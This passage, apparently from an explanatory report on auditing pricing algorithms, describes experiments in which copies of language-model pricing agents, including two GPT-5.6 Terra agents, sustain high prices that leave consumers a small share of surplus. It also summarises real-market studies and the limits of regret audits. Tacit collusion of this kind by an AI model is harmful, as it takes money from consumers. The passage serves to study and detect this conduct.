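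Other set-ups produced high prices. When the model posted one price per round and saw its rival's past prices, two copies of it kept prices so high that consumers received 15% of the available surplus, compared with 95% when two copies used the summaries. In one run, two agents using another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, charged 0.36 in almost every round, and each earned 130 per round. Either could have earned 247 by charging 0.347, so each had a regret of about 117 per round, or 45% of the monopoly profit. An auditor would easily detect regret of this size. In Hartline and colleagues' simulation, where buyers differ in which product they prefer, the overpricing seller's estimated regret was only about 7% of its profit.

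No one appears to have published regret measurements for pricing software in commercial use. Studies of real markets have measured other things. One found that petrol prices in Germany rose substantially in areas with two competing stations after both had adopted algorithmic pricing. Xu and colleagues measured how closely bids moved together in 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. A regret audit would need the probabilities the algorithm used to choose each price, which are often unavailable to outsiders. The 2025 paper shows that an auditor can estimate them from the posted prices if the algorithm changes its probabilities slowly enough, but leaves open how to check that condition from the data.
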